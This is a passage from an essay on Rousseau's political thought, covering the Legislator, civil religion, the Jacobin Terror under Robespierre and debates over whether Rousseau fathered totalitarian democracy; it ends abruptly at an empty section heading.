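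Claire would not have had a vote in Rousseau's republic. Bertram notes that Rousseau imagined only men as citizens, with women subject to the state's authority but given no say in determining the general will. On Hatch's account, people who take no part in making a law are not its authors, so Claire would be obeying other people's law when the collector came for her ten coins.

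## Why does Rousseau want a Legislator to shape the people first?

Rousseau's account of voting assumes that citizens care about the common good and have some idea of how to achieve it. A new people may lack both the concern and the knowledge. Rousseau thinks that individuals may reject a good they can see, and that somebody has to teach the public as a whole "to know what it wills". He gives this job to the Legislator, a founder who drafts a people's first laws and shapes its character but has no power to enact or enforce anything.

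### Good laws and good citizens

Suppose that 100 settlers have to agree on their laws. A sensible law would make each of them put a tenth of his grain into a common store in case of a bad harvest. People who had lived under that law for twenty years would probably support it, because they would have eaten from the store in a bad year and come to see a neighbour's hunger as their own concern. The settlers have no such experience, so each of them sees only the loss of a tenth of his grain, and they vote the law down. They would need to have lived under the law to acquire the outlook that would lead them to pass it.

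Rousseau describes this circle in *The Legislator*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*. For a young people to accept sound principles, he writes, "the effect would have to become the cause", since the social spirit that good laws create would have to exist before the laws. He doubts that explaining the laws patiently would help, because wise men cannot put their ideas into popular language and each person likes only the plan of government that suits his own interest. Good laws also demand immediate and continual sacrifices for remote benefits.

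### What the Legislator does

Rousseau's ideal lawgiver would be an intelligence that understood all human passions but felt none of them. Its happiness would not depend on ours, yet it would be willing to look after ours. "It would take gods to give men laws", Rousseau admits. The nearest human substitute seems to be an outsider, who has no local land to protect or relatives to favour. He reports that most Greek towns asked foreigners to draw up their laws, and that his own city, Geneva, did the same and benefited from it.

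The Legislator studies the people before drafting any laws, much as an architect tests the ground before building. Rousseau thinks most peoples, like most individuals, are teachable only when they are young. A suitable people has no deeply rooted customs, is neither rich nor poor, and is small enough for everyone to know everyone else. Rousseau considers Corsica the only country in Europe still fit to receive laws. He thinks Peter the Great started too early in Russia and tried to turn his subjects into Germans or Englishmen when he should have been making them Russians.

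The Legislator must do more than write laws. Whoever founds a people must feel capable of "changing human nature", by turning individuals who are complete in themselves into parts of a larger whole. Rousseau thinks legislation is perfect when each citizen "is nothing and can do nothing without the rest", provided that together they are at least as strong as they were separately. A settler who used to count his own sacks of grain would come to count the whole valley's. To achieve this, the Legislator works on morals, customs and above all public opinion. Rousseau believes the success of every other law depends on these. The Legislator shapes them "in secret", while appearing to deal only with particular regulations.

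The Legislator still has to persuade the settlers to accept the laws. He has no power to force them, and they would not understand his arguments. So he tells them that the laws come from the gods, which Rousseau calls "persuading without convincing". Rousseau knew that frauds did this too. A man can buy an oracle, he says, or train a bird to whisper in his ear, but such tricks will never found an empire, and only wisdom makes the tie between people last. He offers the survival of Jewish and Islamic law as proof of their founders' greatness. But the settlers have to decide this year whether to trust the Legislator, long before they can see whether his laws last, and bad laws can also last a long time.

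Rousseau describes the Legislator's position as "an authority that is no authority", and two conditions are supposed to keep him from becoming a tyrant. He must hold no office, because someone who commanded both the laws and the people would make the laws serve his own passions. Rousseau's model is Lycurgus, who resigned the throne before he gave Sparta its laws. The people must also vote freely on the draft, and they cannot give up this right even if they want to. Rousseau notes that even the decemvirs, who later tried to keep power in Rome, told the Romans that none of the decemvirs' proposals could become law without the people's consent.

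The vote hardly seems free if the voters believe a god has ordered them to say yes. Rousseau says a people persuaded this way will "obey freely", but a settler who fears a god's anger does not seem much freer than the Roman senators who feared the next emperor's.

### The censor, civil religion and Emile's tutor

Public opinion still needs looking after once the Legislator has gone. One of the officials responsible is the censor, who does not ban books but declares what the public considers honourable or shameful. According to Rousseau, the censor's rulings lose all force as soon as they depart from what people think. He gives the example of duels in France, where acting as a duellist's second had become a craze. A royal edict ended the practice merely by referring to people who were "cowards enough to call upon seconds". When similar edicts called duelling itself cowardly, the public ignored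 them because it had already decided otherwise. So a censor cannot overturn a settled opinion, but he may settle an uncertain one by announcing what it is.

The civil religion is much harsher. The Sovereign draws up a short list of beliefs that every citizen must hold, including a just and powerful God, a life to come in which the wicked suffer, and the sanctity of the social contract and the laws. The list also forbids religious intolerance. Rousseau says the state cannot compel anyone to believe these things, but it may banish those who do not because they are incapable of loving the laws. If someone publicly accepts the beliefs and then behaves as if he does not hold them, the penalty is death.

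In Rousseau's defence, the list is short, the citizens draw it up, and they are free to think what they like about everything else. But a citizen who doubts that the laws are sacred has a strong reason to keep quiet, so anyone who judges by votes or speeches may overestimate how much people agree with the republic's founding principles.

In *A Discourse on Political Economy* (1755), Rousseau had made the government itself responsible for forming citizens. He wrote that it is good to know how to deal with people as they are, but much better "to make them what there is need that they should be". He wanted the state to educate children from infancy, so that they would learn to think of their own existence merely as a part of the state's. He thought that the most absolute authority extends to a man's will as much as to his actions, and that a ruler's greatest talent is to disguise his power so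 that people resent it less.

In the same essay, Rousseau asks how a government can know the general will on a matter that the laws do not cover. He answers that it need not assemble the nation, because the general will is always on the side of the public interest, and rulers need "only to act justly" to be certain of following it. He limits this to well-intentioned governments filling gaps in existing law, and adds that the general will makes itself felt when rulers flout it too openly. But a government that believes itself just could still conclude that it never needs to consult the people, which makes the passage very useful to a ruler who claims to know their true will.

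*The Social Contract* is stricter. Its closest parallel is the chapter on dictatorship, where Rousseau writes that when the country's survival is at stake, the general will is not in doubt, because the people's first intention is that the state should not perish. A dictator may then suspend the laws for a short, fixed term, six months in Rome, and can do anything "except make laws".

In *Emile; Or, On Education*, his book about bringing up a boy, Rousseau tells the tutor to let his pupil "always think he is master while you are really master". He says no subjection is so complete as one that "preserves the forms of freedom". The pupil should do only what he wants, but he should want only what the tutor wants him to, and he should never say a word the tutor could not have predicted. Software able to predict and persuade citizens might bring this ideal closer.

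To show how this works, Rousseau tells a story about a spoilt boy he once looked after. The boy demanded a walk, and when Rousseau refused to come, the boy said he would go alone and told the footman to follow him. The footman, whom Rousseau had secretly told what to say, replied that he was too busy.

Rousseau had a serious educational reason for hiding the tutor's control. He thought that a child who is always taking orders stops thinking for himself, while a child who believes he faces only facts and obstacles learns to reason. Adults often arrange things for small children without telling them, but *Rousseau's great legislator*, an essay on his figures of authority, notes that the tutor is still willing to use deceit when Emile is grown up and about to marry.

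### Can a people authorise whoever formed it?

Suppose the founder tells the settlers that a river god demands the common store, and they vote for it by 80 to 20. Forty years later, after his death, 100 of their descendants vote by 95 to 5 to keep it. Neither group is both competent to judge his work and independent of him. The settlers had their own outlook, but by Rousseau's account they judged badly, and the founder had deceived them. Their descendants may judge well, but by standards he gave them.

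The 95 votes are weak evidence that the store is a good idea if the founder could have brought people up to approve of almost anything, including a store from which only his own family ate. The votes may reflect little more than his own opinion.

Even so, approval may bind the people who give it as well as provide evidence. A woman whose parents taught her to value honesty is still bound by her promises, even though she did not choose that value. In the same way, the vote of the settlers' descendants might make the law binding on them. But her promises do not give her parents the right to run her life, and a vote to keep the store would not have given the founder a right to rule. Rousseau does not rely on the vote for such a right, since the Legislator does not rule.

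A defender of Rousseau can add that something shapes every people. Without a founder, the habits of the old country or the richest family in the valley would have shaped the settlers. Shklar (1964) writes in *Rousseau's Images of Authority* that Rousseau sees people as free by nature but bound to enslave one another if left to themselves. Waiting for a popular will that nothing has shaped would leave the shaping to the strongest, whereas the Legislator at least gains neither land nor office from it.

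This is a good reply, but not all influences are equal. Someone who grows up among quarrelling relatives and rival preachers can compare what they tell her, and she has much less to compare if one man has planned her whole upbringing. A founder might also want something other than power. Rousseau's own ideal lawgiver looks forward to "a distant glory", and a man might sacrifice the settlers' happiness to be remembered as the one who made them.

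Rousseau's better defence is his remark that a people can always change its laws, even good ones, because nobody has the right to stop it from harming itself. If the settlers' descendants can hear the case against the store and abolish it, their decision to keep it carries some weight. Whether they can do so depends on how the founder formed them. If the valley's schools teach children to check the store's accounts and argue about them, they will be able to say no as adults, whereas a pupil brought up to want only what his tutor wants will not, even if nobody forbids him.

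Others doubt that the problem can be solved at all. In *Between Decision and Deliberation*, Honig (2007) calls it the "paradox of politics", a circle in which good laws require good people, who in turn require good laws. Honig argues that the Legislator, usually taken as Rousseau's solution, also makes the problem worse, because his arrival compromises the autonomy or equality that the people need to will freely. The problem also continues after the founding. Every day new citizens are born or immigrate, existing citizens make mistakes or disagree, and democracies keep forming them all in ways they do not freely choose.

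Honig takes up a criticism by the political theorist William Connolly, who admired Rousseau's statement of the problem but thought Rousseau had confined it to the beginning of a state. Confining it there lets readers imagine that politics will later be free of the problem, and hides the force that continues after the founding. Connolly's example is the inequality between men and women in the household, which Rousseau's republic treats as natural.

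Honig adds that each of Rousseau's attempted solutions only moves the difficulty elsewhere. In the case of the trained bird, for example, the settlers need a Legislator because they lack judgment, but they need judgment to tell him from a fraud. If Honig is right, a founder who plans to stay until the people are ready will never leave.

Rousseau may also want a Legislator simply because he had so little trust in ordinary people. Shklar finds him torn between two thoughts. If people alone caused their misery, they may be able to end it, but those who made their own chains can hardly be expected to want to take them off, or to know how. The second thought suggests that they need an outsider's help. Rousseau also writes that the public must see things as they are "and sometimes as they ought to appear to it", which suggests that he did not fully respect its judgment.

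Yet Rousseau gives those same people a veto over the laws proposed by a Legislator far wiser than they are. Perhaps he thought that they could recognise an oppressive law even though they could not devise a good one. That would explain why he gives them a vote, but it fits badly with his claim that they cannot appreciate good laws until they have lived under them.

Rousseau bars the Legislator from governing and requires the people's free vote on his laws. A ruler who both forms the citizens and governs them, as Robespierre would try to do, benefits from making them obedient. If he also abolishes the free vote, they have no lawful way to tell him that he has failed.

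Rousseau suggested looking at when a would-be founder acts. He wrote that laws should be introduced in a time of peace and plenty, because usurpers choose troubled times and use public terror to pass laws that people would never adopt "in cold blood". But he also allowed that civil war and revolution can, in rare cases, renew an old people, as he believed they had in Sparta, Rome, Holland and Switzerland. A revolutionary remaking his country in the middle of a war could claim that it was one of these rare cases.

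## Did the Jacobins rule in the name of the general will?

The Jacobins claimed to speak for the general will even before they came to power. In the summer of 1792 Robespierre told the French departments that the Jacobins belonged to no party and served no faction, and that "our will is the general will". An essay in The New York Review of Books (1985), which quotes the address, says many supporters of the Revolution accepted this claim. Once in power, the Jacobins still claimed to speak for the people but no longer asked them to vote.

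### From the republic to the Terror

On 10 August 1792 an armed rising in Paris overthrew the monarchy. Nearly all adult men could then vote for a National Convention, which declared a republic in September and ordered the king's execution in January 1793. By the spring France was at war with most of its neighbours, and peasant armies in the Vendée, in western France, were fighting the republic. In early June armed national guardsmen surrounded the Convention, and the deputies voted to arrest 29 of their moderate colleagues. The Nation's *For Reasons of State*, a review essay on two books about the period, notes that the arrests provoked more resistance.

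Later that month the Convention finished a democratic constitution and put it to the voters. About 1.8 million men voted for it and fewer than 20,000 against, although most eligible voters stayed away. The constitution never took effect, and on 10 October the Convention declared the government "revolutionary until the peace". The decree, reprinted in Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)*, also put ministers and generals under the surveillance of the Committee of Public Safety, a small group of deputies that Robespierre had joined in July.

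The Law of Suspects of 17 September 1793 had already ordered the arrest of anyone whose conduct, associations or writings showed them to be an enemy of liberty. The Law of 22 Prairial (10 June 1794) sped up political trials and made death the only penalty. On 27 July, with French armies winning, Robespierre's fellow deputies had him arrested, and he was guillotined the next day.

In the 1930s the historian Donald Greer counted 16,594 death sentences under the Terror. He estimated that deaths in prison and executions without trial brought the total to between 35,000 and 40,000. Levine (1978), in *Robespierre*, also puts the total at about 40,000 and says that most of the executions took place in the Vendée, Lyon and other areas in open rebellion. The encyclopedia entry *Law of Suspects* gives an estimate of more than 200,000 detainees, most of whom never stood trial. None of these figures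 includes everyone who died in the Vendée's civil war, which according to *The Nation* killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands.

### The vote on the king's sentence

In December 1792, while the Convention was trying the king, some deputies proposed letting the country's local assemblies, 44,000 of them by Robespierre's count, decide his sentence. They argued that asking the people would do no harm if they wanted the king dead, and that the Convention had no right to order his death if they did not.

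Robespierre replied on 28 December, in a speech printed in *Discours par Maximilien Robespierre*. He said he had no doubt that the people wanted the king dead, if "the people" meant the majority of the nation, including its poorest and purest part. He said this majority had shown its wish by overthrowing the king, and he called the rising of 10 August the only time the people had expressed its own will. In his view, the proposed appeal to the people would really be an appeal to the people's enemies against what the people had done.

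Much of Robespierre's speech is about who would attend the assemblies. Farmers and craftsmen, he argued, would not leave the work they lived on to spend days discussing the penal code, and soldiers at the front could not attend. That would leave the assemblies to lawyers, rich men and former nobles, who could talk simple people into pitying the king. He also feared that the assemblies would still be arguing when foreign armies attacked in the new year, and that they might reopen the question of whether to have a republic.

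These serious objections to holding that vote are also reasons to hold a better one. Robespierre had some idea of how to do so. In April 1793 he proposed a declaration of rights that would require society to ensure that citizens who lived by their work could attend assemblies without endangering their families' livelihood.

In December, however, Robespierre answered his opponents with a dilemma of his own. If intrigue dominated the assemblies, he argued, the vote would bring back tyranny. If reason and the love of liberty prevailed, the citizens would be indignant that their deputies had not dared to do their duty. He could therefore have explained away either result, by blaming a vote for mercy on schemers who had captured the assemblies or by taking a vote for death as proof that there had been no need to ask.

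Another of his arguments did not depend on knowing the people's will. He said the voters had sent the deputies to Paris to settle the matter, and would not have entrusted their interests to anyone if they had had time to judge trials themselves. Burke could have said much the same to the voters of Bristol. This argument would have allowed the Convention to sentence the king even if most French people preferred mercy.

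It is also doubtful that the rising of 10 August was the people's own decision. Parisians carried it out with the help of volunteers from the provinces, and Robespierre wrote in his April draft that no portion of the people may exercise the power of the whole. A defender could reply that voters all over France afterwards elected the Convention, which then abolished the monarchy. That is some evidence that the voters accepted the rising, but little evidence of what they thought the king deserved.

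The Convention rejected the appeal to the people and condemned the king to death.

### Who counted as the people

During the debate Robespierre said he had always thought "people" and "nation" meant the same thing. He now understood the people to be the nation minus the formerly privileged and the *honnêtes gens* (respectable folk), whom he called crooks. He was afraid of the assemblies because these men could still vote.

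A note from the middle of 1793, usually attributed to Robespierre and excerpted by Alpha History, begins "There must be one will". It goes on to say that this will must be either republican or royalist, and that a republican will requires republican ministers, newspapers and deputies. Whoever wrote the note thought the government would have to create a single will rather than find one by counting votes.

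In his speech of 25 December 1793, *Rapport sur les principes du gouvernement révolutionnaire*, Robespierre defended a government that had shelved the constitution. He never mentioned the general will, and based the government's legitimacy on the safety of the people and on necessity. But the voters had approved the constitution, so he needed their authority to suspend it. He told the deputies that the French people had "ordered you to wait for the return of calm", though nobody had held a vote on waiting. He also said that the people's "unanimous wishes" had drowned out the clamour of aristocrats and federalists, as the Jacobins called the rebels in the provincial cities. Those wishes could be unanimous only if the aristocrats and federalists were not part of the people.

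In the same speech Robespierre said that the government owed good citizens its full protection and owed the enemies of the people "only death". But he also warned that liberty would be lost on the day such power fell into impure hands, and that treating every overzealous patriot as a criminal would destroy the republic's own supporters. He asked who would draw the line between opposite excesses and answered "the love of country and of truth", which an accused person could not appeal to.

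On 5 February 1794 Robespierre gave the Convention a fuller theory, in *On the Moral and Political Principles of Domestic Policy*. In a democracy, he said, the sovereign people does for itself whatever it can do well and leaves the rest to delegates. Virtue sustains such a government, and by virtue he meant love of one's country and its laws, which involves putting the public interest before every private one. He argued that in a revolution the government also needs terror, to lead the people by reason and their enemies by terror. He held that society owes protection only to peaceable citizens, and that "the only citizens in the Republic are the republicans". He considered royalists and conspirators strangers or enemies.

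So a royalist whose vote Robespierre had feared fourteen months earlier was no longer a citizen. Later in February, Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just, Robespierre's closest ally on the Committee, called in *Report On the Incarcerated* for the people's sovereignty to be "purged of the aristocrats". Robespierre did ask what would control the people's representatives, but he could suggest only the representative body's "own virtue".

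The laws made it easy to be counted as outside the people. Under the Law of Suspects, former nobles and their relatives were suspect unless they had "constantly demonstrated their devotion to the Revolution". Anyone the authorities had refused a certificate of patriotism was also suspect. The Law of 22 Prairial defined enemies of the people so broadly that a committed republican could easily fit the description. It included anyone who sought to disparage the Convention, mislead opinion, or spread discouragement in order to help foreign tyrants.

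The same law provided counsel for slandered patriots but not for conspirators. So the court had to decide whether a man was a conspirator before it could decide whether he was entitled to counsel to argue that he wasn't. According to the article *The Law of 22 Prairial*, courts sentenced 1,400 people to death in the seven weeks that followed.

### Was Robespierre following Rousseau?

Robespierre began his speech of December 1793 by saying that the theory of revolutionary government was as new as the Revolution, and that nobody should look for it in the books of political writers. Levine takes the remark seriously, and his article's subtitle calls Robespierre a "Critic of Rousseau". He asks whether the two men's ideas agree, leaving aside how far Rousseau influenced Robespierre. He does find echoes, as when Robespierre used Rousseau's words about laws engraved in men's hearts instead of on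 marble.

Rousseau and Robespierre differ sharply on emergency government, however. Rousseau's dictator preserves an existing state, serves a short, fixed term and cannot make laws. Robespierre said that the purpose of revolutionary government was to found a republic, and it was to last until peace, with no fixed end date. The Convention did limit this government by voting on the Committee's membership every month. But the Convention's deputies passed measures that the people never ratified, and Rousseau did not consider such measures laws.

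Some of its decrees were also about particular people. The decree Robespierre proposed at the end of his December speech ordered the prosecutor to try several men by name, including the son of a guillotined general. By Rousseau's standard, this was an act of government rather than a law.

Rousseau accepted silence as consent only if people were free to object, but by June 1794 a citizen could be executed for disparaging the Convention. *Revolutionizing Rousseau* (Najdek, 2008) points out that Rousseau wanted the people's control over the government to grow with the government's power; during the Terror, only the government's power grew.

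The Jacobins could still find support in Rousseau. He wrote that a criminal who attacks the laws is no longer a member of the state, so in executing him "we slay not so much the citizen as an enemy". This is close to saying that only republicans are citizens. But as Najdek shows, Rousseau then says the state may not execute anyone it can safely leave alive, even to make an example of him.

The essay in The New York Review of Books nevertheless calls Robespierre a "most faithful disciple" of Rousseau in speaking for the general will. It cites Rousseau's unfinished constitution for Corsica, in which the islanders' leader was to tell them to be silent because he would speak in the name of all, and then ask anyone who did not consent to leave. The scene is authoritarian, but it describes an oath that founds a state, and in *The Social Contract* the people who join a state then vote on its laws.

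The essay also observes that Robespierre acted as both Legislator and censor, two roles that Rousseau kept separate. He sat on the governing committee, although Rousseau forbade the Legislator to govern. Robespierre kept Rousseau's language of virtue and a single will but dropped the free vote that was supposed to show whether a leader had understood that will correctly.

### Why the Terror happened

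Historians disagree about how much this way of thinking had to do with the killing. *Terror, Trauma and the 'Young Marx' Explanation of Jacobin Politics* (Higonnet, 2006) surveys two centuries of explanations. François Furet held that the Terror began as a demand arising from political belief and then became a set of repressive institutions. Keith Baker traces it to September 1789, when the National Assembly debated whether the king could delay laws. He argues that the deputies were "in the long run" opting for the Terror when they chose the theory of a single general will over a politics that recognised different interests.

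This helps explain why the Jacobins did not accept any opposition as legitimate. If the people has one will, a party that opposes it can only be mistaken or treacherous. But much could have gone differently over those four years. Early in the Revolution, Robespierre had opposed the death penalty and defended a free press. Higonnet objects that Furet and Baker show little interest in how the ideas spread through French society.

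Admiring Rousseau did not make someone a supporter of the Terror either. According to *The New York Review of Books*, the deputies who overthrew Robespierre moved Rousseau's remains to the Pantheon that October, in a procession that carried *The Social Contract* on a velvet cushion.

Dan Edelstein offers a different intellectual explanation in *The Terror of Natural Right* (2009). He argues that the Jacobins tried to found a republic on natural right alone, and that the natural right tradition allowed them to treat some people as enemies of humanity whom ordinary law did not protect. Robespierre's speeches contain evidence for this. He wanted the Convention to declare the king a criminal against humanity, and his draft declaration calls kings slaves in revolt against the human race and against nature. If Edelstein is right, the general will mattered less than it seems, because the Jacobins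 would not have needed the people's consent to kill an enemy of humanity.

In *The Mystery of the Terror*, her review of Edelstein's book, Jourdan objects that he attributes to all the Jacobins ideas that belonged mainly to Saint-Just. The Convention also wrote many ordinary laws, and ordinary courts kept working throughout the Terror. Her best argument is that American and Dutch revolutionaries also invoked natural right and public safety against their enemies, but their repression was shorter and killed far fewer people, so the doctrine cannot explain the difference by itself. This comparison is also a problem for Baker if revolutionaries elsewhere spoke of a single popular will too.

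Other historians start from the war. Alphonse Aulard, writing at the end of the nineteenth century, saw the Terror as a rational response to military danger. Albert Mathiez emphasized food shortages and social conflict more, and Richard Cobb studied the civilian "people's armies" that seized grain for the towns, whose conduct varied greatly from place to place. Most of the executions happened where there was armed revolt, which supports this kind of explanation.

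The dates fit less well, because the Law of 22 Prairial came after the most immediate dangers had eased. Jourdan says the republic was by then victorious on all fronts. She suggests that fear had become habitual, so officials saw treachery behind every failure. Even so, some deputies sent to the provinces wrote of "men gone astray" who needed persuading, which shows that Jacobins could still distinguish opponents from traitors.

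More recent accounts also blame Robespierre less. The Nation describes the Terror as strategies that a shifting coalition devised haphazardly because its plans had too little support. Robespierre had to persuade colleagues on the Committee. In September 1793, demonstrators entered the Convention to demand that it make terror "the order of the day". Many deputies who later blamed him had been more extreme than he was. This is a useful correction, but a coalition that improvises can still share assumptions about who its enemies are.

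The evidence suggests that war and revolt explain most of the killing and where it happened. The belief in a single will better explains why the government also turned on republicans who disagreed with it, and why it could do so without admitting that it had stopped representing the people. Invasion gave the Convention a reason to postpone elections and lock up people who were helping the enemy, but not to execute a man for disparaging the Convention.

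## Was Rousseau a source of totalitarian democracy?

Jacob Talmon's *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952) argues that the Jacobins' belief in a single popular will passed to later revolutionaries and led to the communist dictatorships of the twentieth century. Talmon considered Rousseau's general will the "driving force" of this tradition. Some of Rousseau's readers regard the charge as slander.

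### Talmon's two democracies

Talmon divides democratic thought into a liberal school and a totalitarian one, both of which value liberty highly. Liberal democrats treat politics as trial and error, and think that much of life lies outside it. Totalitarian democrats assume "a sole and exclusive truth in politics", a perfect arrangement of society that people are bound to reach, and they see political significance in everything people think and do.

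If there is only one right way to live together, it is hard to see how people can be free to reject it. Talmon calls this the paradox of freedom. The totalitarian democrat answers that the right arrangement comes from people's own reason and will, so accepting it only gives them what they wanted. On this view, anyone who objects would accept the arrangement if people were "as they were meant to be". A government that thinks this way can ignore or coerce objectors and still consider itself democratic.

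In Talmon's view, the general will is a "Cartesian truth" that anybody who reasoned clearly would accept. (This is close to the transcendent reading.) But Rousseau also wanted the people to will it themselves, and they may not yet do so. Until they are ready, a "vanguard of the enlightened" rules and speaks for them.

Gracchus Babeuf and his followers, who plotted in 1796 to overthrow the French government and abolish private property, took this step openly. One of them, Philippe Buonarroti, later explained that people corrupted by inequality could not choose well right after a revolution, so a small revolutionary authority would have to govern first. The ministers of the invented city could likewise postpone a vote on the road charge until they themselves judged that the citizens had learned to care about clean air.

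Talmon restricted his charge to the left. He thought right-wing totalitarians started from the nation or the race and believed people were weak and corrupt, so he would not call them democrats of any kind. Bertrand Russell was less careful in 1945, when he wrote that Hitler was "an outcome of Rousseau".

### Constant's criticism and Berlin's radio lecture

The accusation is much older than the word "totalitarian". *Aspects of Rousseau's Political Thought* (Kateb, 1961) traces it to the liberal writer Benjamin Constant, who settled in Paris the year after Robespierre fell. In *Principles of Politics* (1815), Constant agreed that legitimate authority comes from the general will but denied that this authority is unlimited. Rousseau had argued that a person who gives himself to all gives himself to nobody. Constant replied that a whole people cannot use its power directly and has to hand it to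 particular men, so the citizen gives himself to whoever acts in the people's name.

This objection would apply even to a people that counted every vote fairly, so it does not depend on treating the general will as a hidden truth. Constant also thought Rousseau loved liberty and had given tyrants excuses by mistake.

Berlin was much ruder about Rousseau. Brooke (2017), in *Isaiah Berlin and the Origins of the ‘Totalitarian’ Rousseau*, quotes Berlin's radio lecture of 5 November 1952, in which he compared Rousseau to "a mad mathematician", called him a "guttersnipe of genius" and named Hitler and Mussolini among his heirs. Berlin's 1958 lecture is far more temperate.

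Berlin was privately unsure of his case. Eight weeks after the broadcast he wrote to Talmon that he still felt "terribly obscure and muddled about Rousseau". He went through what Rousseau actually says and found most of it reasonable. Rousseau says voters should ask what is good for the community, everyone may speak in the assembly, and the losers then comply, as they do in most democratic bodies. Berlin still objected that Rousseau thought political questions had objectively true answers which his method was guaranteed to find, and got carried away with describing the people as a living body. "Is this all?" Berlin asked, and he admitted he did not know.

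Brooke thinks Berlin never read Rousseau's arguments patiently, and that he read them through later philosophers. Berlin's talk of "true selves" and "real wills" owes much to British idealists such as Bernard Bosanquet, whose ideas the generation that taught Berlin had attacked. Edgar W. Jones, a reader of *The Times*, made a similar complaint in 1952. Jones took the general will to be simply each person's own will, adjusted to take account of other people's. This reading makes Rousseau sound too harmless, because Rousseau also wanted a Legislator to remake the citizens before they voted.

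The charge can mean that Rousseau's text already allows a vanguard to rule, that his books helped to cause later totalitarian regimes, or that his arguments lead to such regimes whatever he intended. These claims need different evidence, and Shorten (2015) separates them in *Rethinking Totalitarian Ideology* when he discusses how an old book can be a source of a modern ideology.

### Does Rousseau's text allow a vanguard?

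In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau forbids most of what a vanguard does. Nobody can will on the people's behalf, and even the Legislator's drafts need a free vote. Talmon might reply that these rules are meant for a people already fit to vote, and that Rousseau thought few peoples were. But Rousseau gave nobody the right to rule the others until they were ready. Early in the book, he says that even the strongest man cannot always remain master unless he "transforms strength into right, and obedience into duty", and he then denies that force can do this. A vanguard that seizes power and calls its orders the people's will is trying to turn force into right.

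The "Discourse on Political Economy" supports Talmon's view better, since a vanguard could quote its remark that rulers need only act justly to follow the general will.

Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, defends Rousseau by stressing the difference between the sovereign and the government. In *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016), he borrows Thomas Hobbes's image of a sovereign that can sleep while its ministers govern. On this view, Rousseau's citizens wake to vote on fundamental laws and leave everything else to a government that cannot change those laws. A ruling communist party, by contrast, both makes the law and carries it out.

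*Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty*, by McKay, contrasts two lessons drawn from Rousseau. The "sleeping sovereignty" view favours rare constitutional referendums. The other view holds that the general will requires a nation to unite behind one leader, whom it approves in votes that he calls. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte held such a vote in December 1851, less than three weeks after he seized power in France, and won by about 7.4 million to 640,000. Rousseau did not write about modern referendums, but he wanted the dates of the people's assemblies and their opening questions fixed in advance, and a ruler who chooses the date and the question himself escapes that control.

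The philosopher Joshua Cohen answers the charge that Rousseau dissolved citizens into a collective person. In *Rousseau: A Free Community of Equals* (2010), he argues that Rousseau's citizens keep their private interests but share an idea of the common good, which they put first when they make laws. The common good consists of things each citizen needs, such as personal security and liberty, so a policy that sacrificed some citizens to the glory of the state would not serve it.

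Rousseau's *Letters from the Mountains* supports Cohen to some extent. In it, he told the people of Geneva that they were merchants and craftsmen busy with their own work and profits, not Romans or Spartans. In Talmon's account, the Spartan or Roman whom totalitarian democrats admired had no life or interests outside the community. But Rousseau admired Sparta too, and his plans for public education come closer to Talmon's description.

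Kateb calls the attacks on Rousseau "slanders" and holds Talmon mainly responsible for the charge of totalitarianism. He also thinks Rousseau's defenders are wrong to respond by portraying him as an individualist. This seems fair. Rousseau asked citizens to give up much more of themselves than a liberal would, but he did not let a ruler or a party decide for them what the general will was.

### Did his books cause later regimes?

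Some revolutionaries did use Rousseau. At his trial in 1797, Babeuf read out many extracts from Rousseau and other philosophers, and asked why he should be tried for taking the Revolution's teachers seriously. Talmon opens the first part of his book with several quotations, including the poet Heinrich Heine's remark that Robespierre was merely Rousseau's bloody hand.

But quoting an author does not show that he caused anything. A man on trial for his life has good reason to cite writers his judges admire. The political theorist Bernard Manin concedes that Rousseau thought of the people as having a single will, and that the Jacobins could have used *The Social Contract* to justify emergency government and the loss of individual rights. But he points out that they did not. Robespierre's advice not to look in books for the theory of revolutionary government supports Manin. The historian Mona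 Ozouf, however, blamed Rousseau's influence for the revolutionaries' cult of unity.

The case for Rousseau's causal influence is weaker for Stalin than for Babeuf. Shorten asks how indirect an influence can become before we should stop calling the earlier writer a source. He sketches a plausible line of descent to Stalin through Marx and Lenin, but it starts with the utopian socialists, especially Charles Fourier, and he adds that other accounts are possible. He also warns against hindsight, quoting the historian Fritz Stern's remark that nobody in 1880 could have imagined a Hitler.

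Talmon's method makes his causal claim hard to test. He set out to describe a state of mind, which he compared to a religion, and he counted Jacobins, communists and anarchists as believers in it despite their quarrels. He deliberately left out what he called the objective forces that concentrate power, such as modern methods of production, so we cannot learn from his book how much the ideas mattered compared with those forces. He also found the belief in a single natural order in many other writers of the period, including Helvétius and Holbach. If he was right about them, revolutionaries who had never read Rousseau might have reached similar conclusions.

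Commentary's *Two Varieties of Democracy* (1952), a review of Talmon's book, also objected to his definition of modern totalitarian democracy as "a dictatorship resting on popular enthusiasm". The reviewer thought Talmon had mistaken the regimes' myth about themselves for a fact. Talmon himself had shown that the elections of 1793 were rigged. If a regime has to rig its votes, its survival depends less on a popular faith inherited from Rousseau.

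The Jacobins and Babeuf took much of their language from Rousseau, and he probably made it easier for them to believe that their opponents had no legitimate place in politics. There is little evidence that he caused anything in the twentieth century.

### Do his arguments lead there anyway?

Talmon's case is more plausible as a claim about logic. Suppose that the common interest is a fact, that most people can be wrong about it, and that a law has authority because it serves that interest. It seems to follow that whoever sees the common interest most clearly should make the laws.

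That conclusion also assumes that we can tell who sees the common interest most clearly and that seeing it gives that person a right to rule. Rousseau rejected both assumptions, since he trusted only a free vote to confirm the general will and gave even the wise Legislator no power.

Talmon also confuses believing that there is a right answer with believing that one already has it. Engineers test a bridge because whether it will hold is a question of fact. Similarly, someone who thinks there is a right answer about the road charge might want a trial period followed by another vote, because trial and error makes little sense unless it is possible to be wrong. Shorten has a similar worry, and calls Talmon's division between two democracies even blunter than the oppositions Berlin and Karl Popper relied on.

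Even so, Rousseau's theory is easy to misuse. A leader who is convinced he knows the general will needs to drop only the requirement of a vote, and he can claim he is just postponing the vote. As an excuse, he can cite Rousseau's own statements that the people are often deceived and that a vote can go wrong when there are factions.

Judith Shklar doubted that Rousseau intended a programme. In *Men and Citizens* (1969), she read his ideal republic as a standard for judging existing societies, and the general will as above all a will against inequality. Brooke likewise notes that Rousseau expected an age of violent revolutions and thought no good would come of them. This pessimism makes him an unlikely founder of a movement whose members, according to Talmon, expected the perfect society to arrive soon. But Shklar's defence rests on what Rousseau intended, and more hopeful readers could still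 treat his republic as something to build.

### Rights, factions and the Legislator

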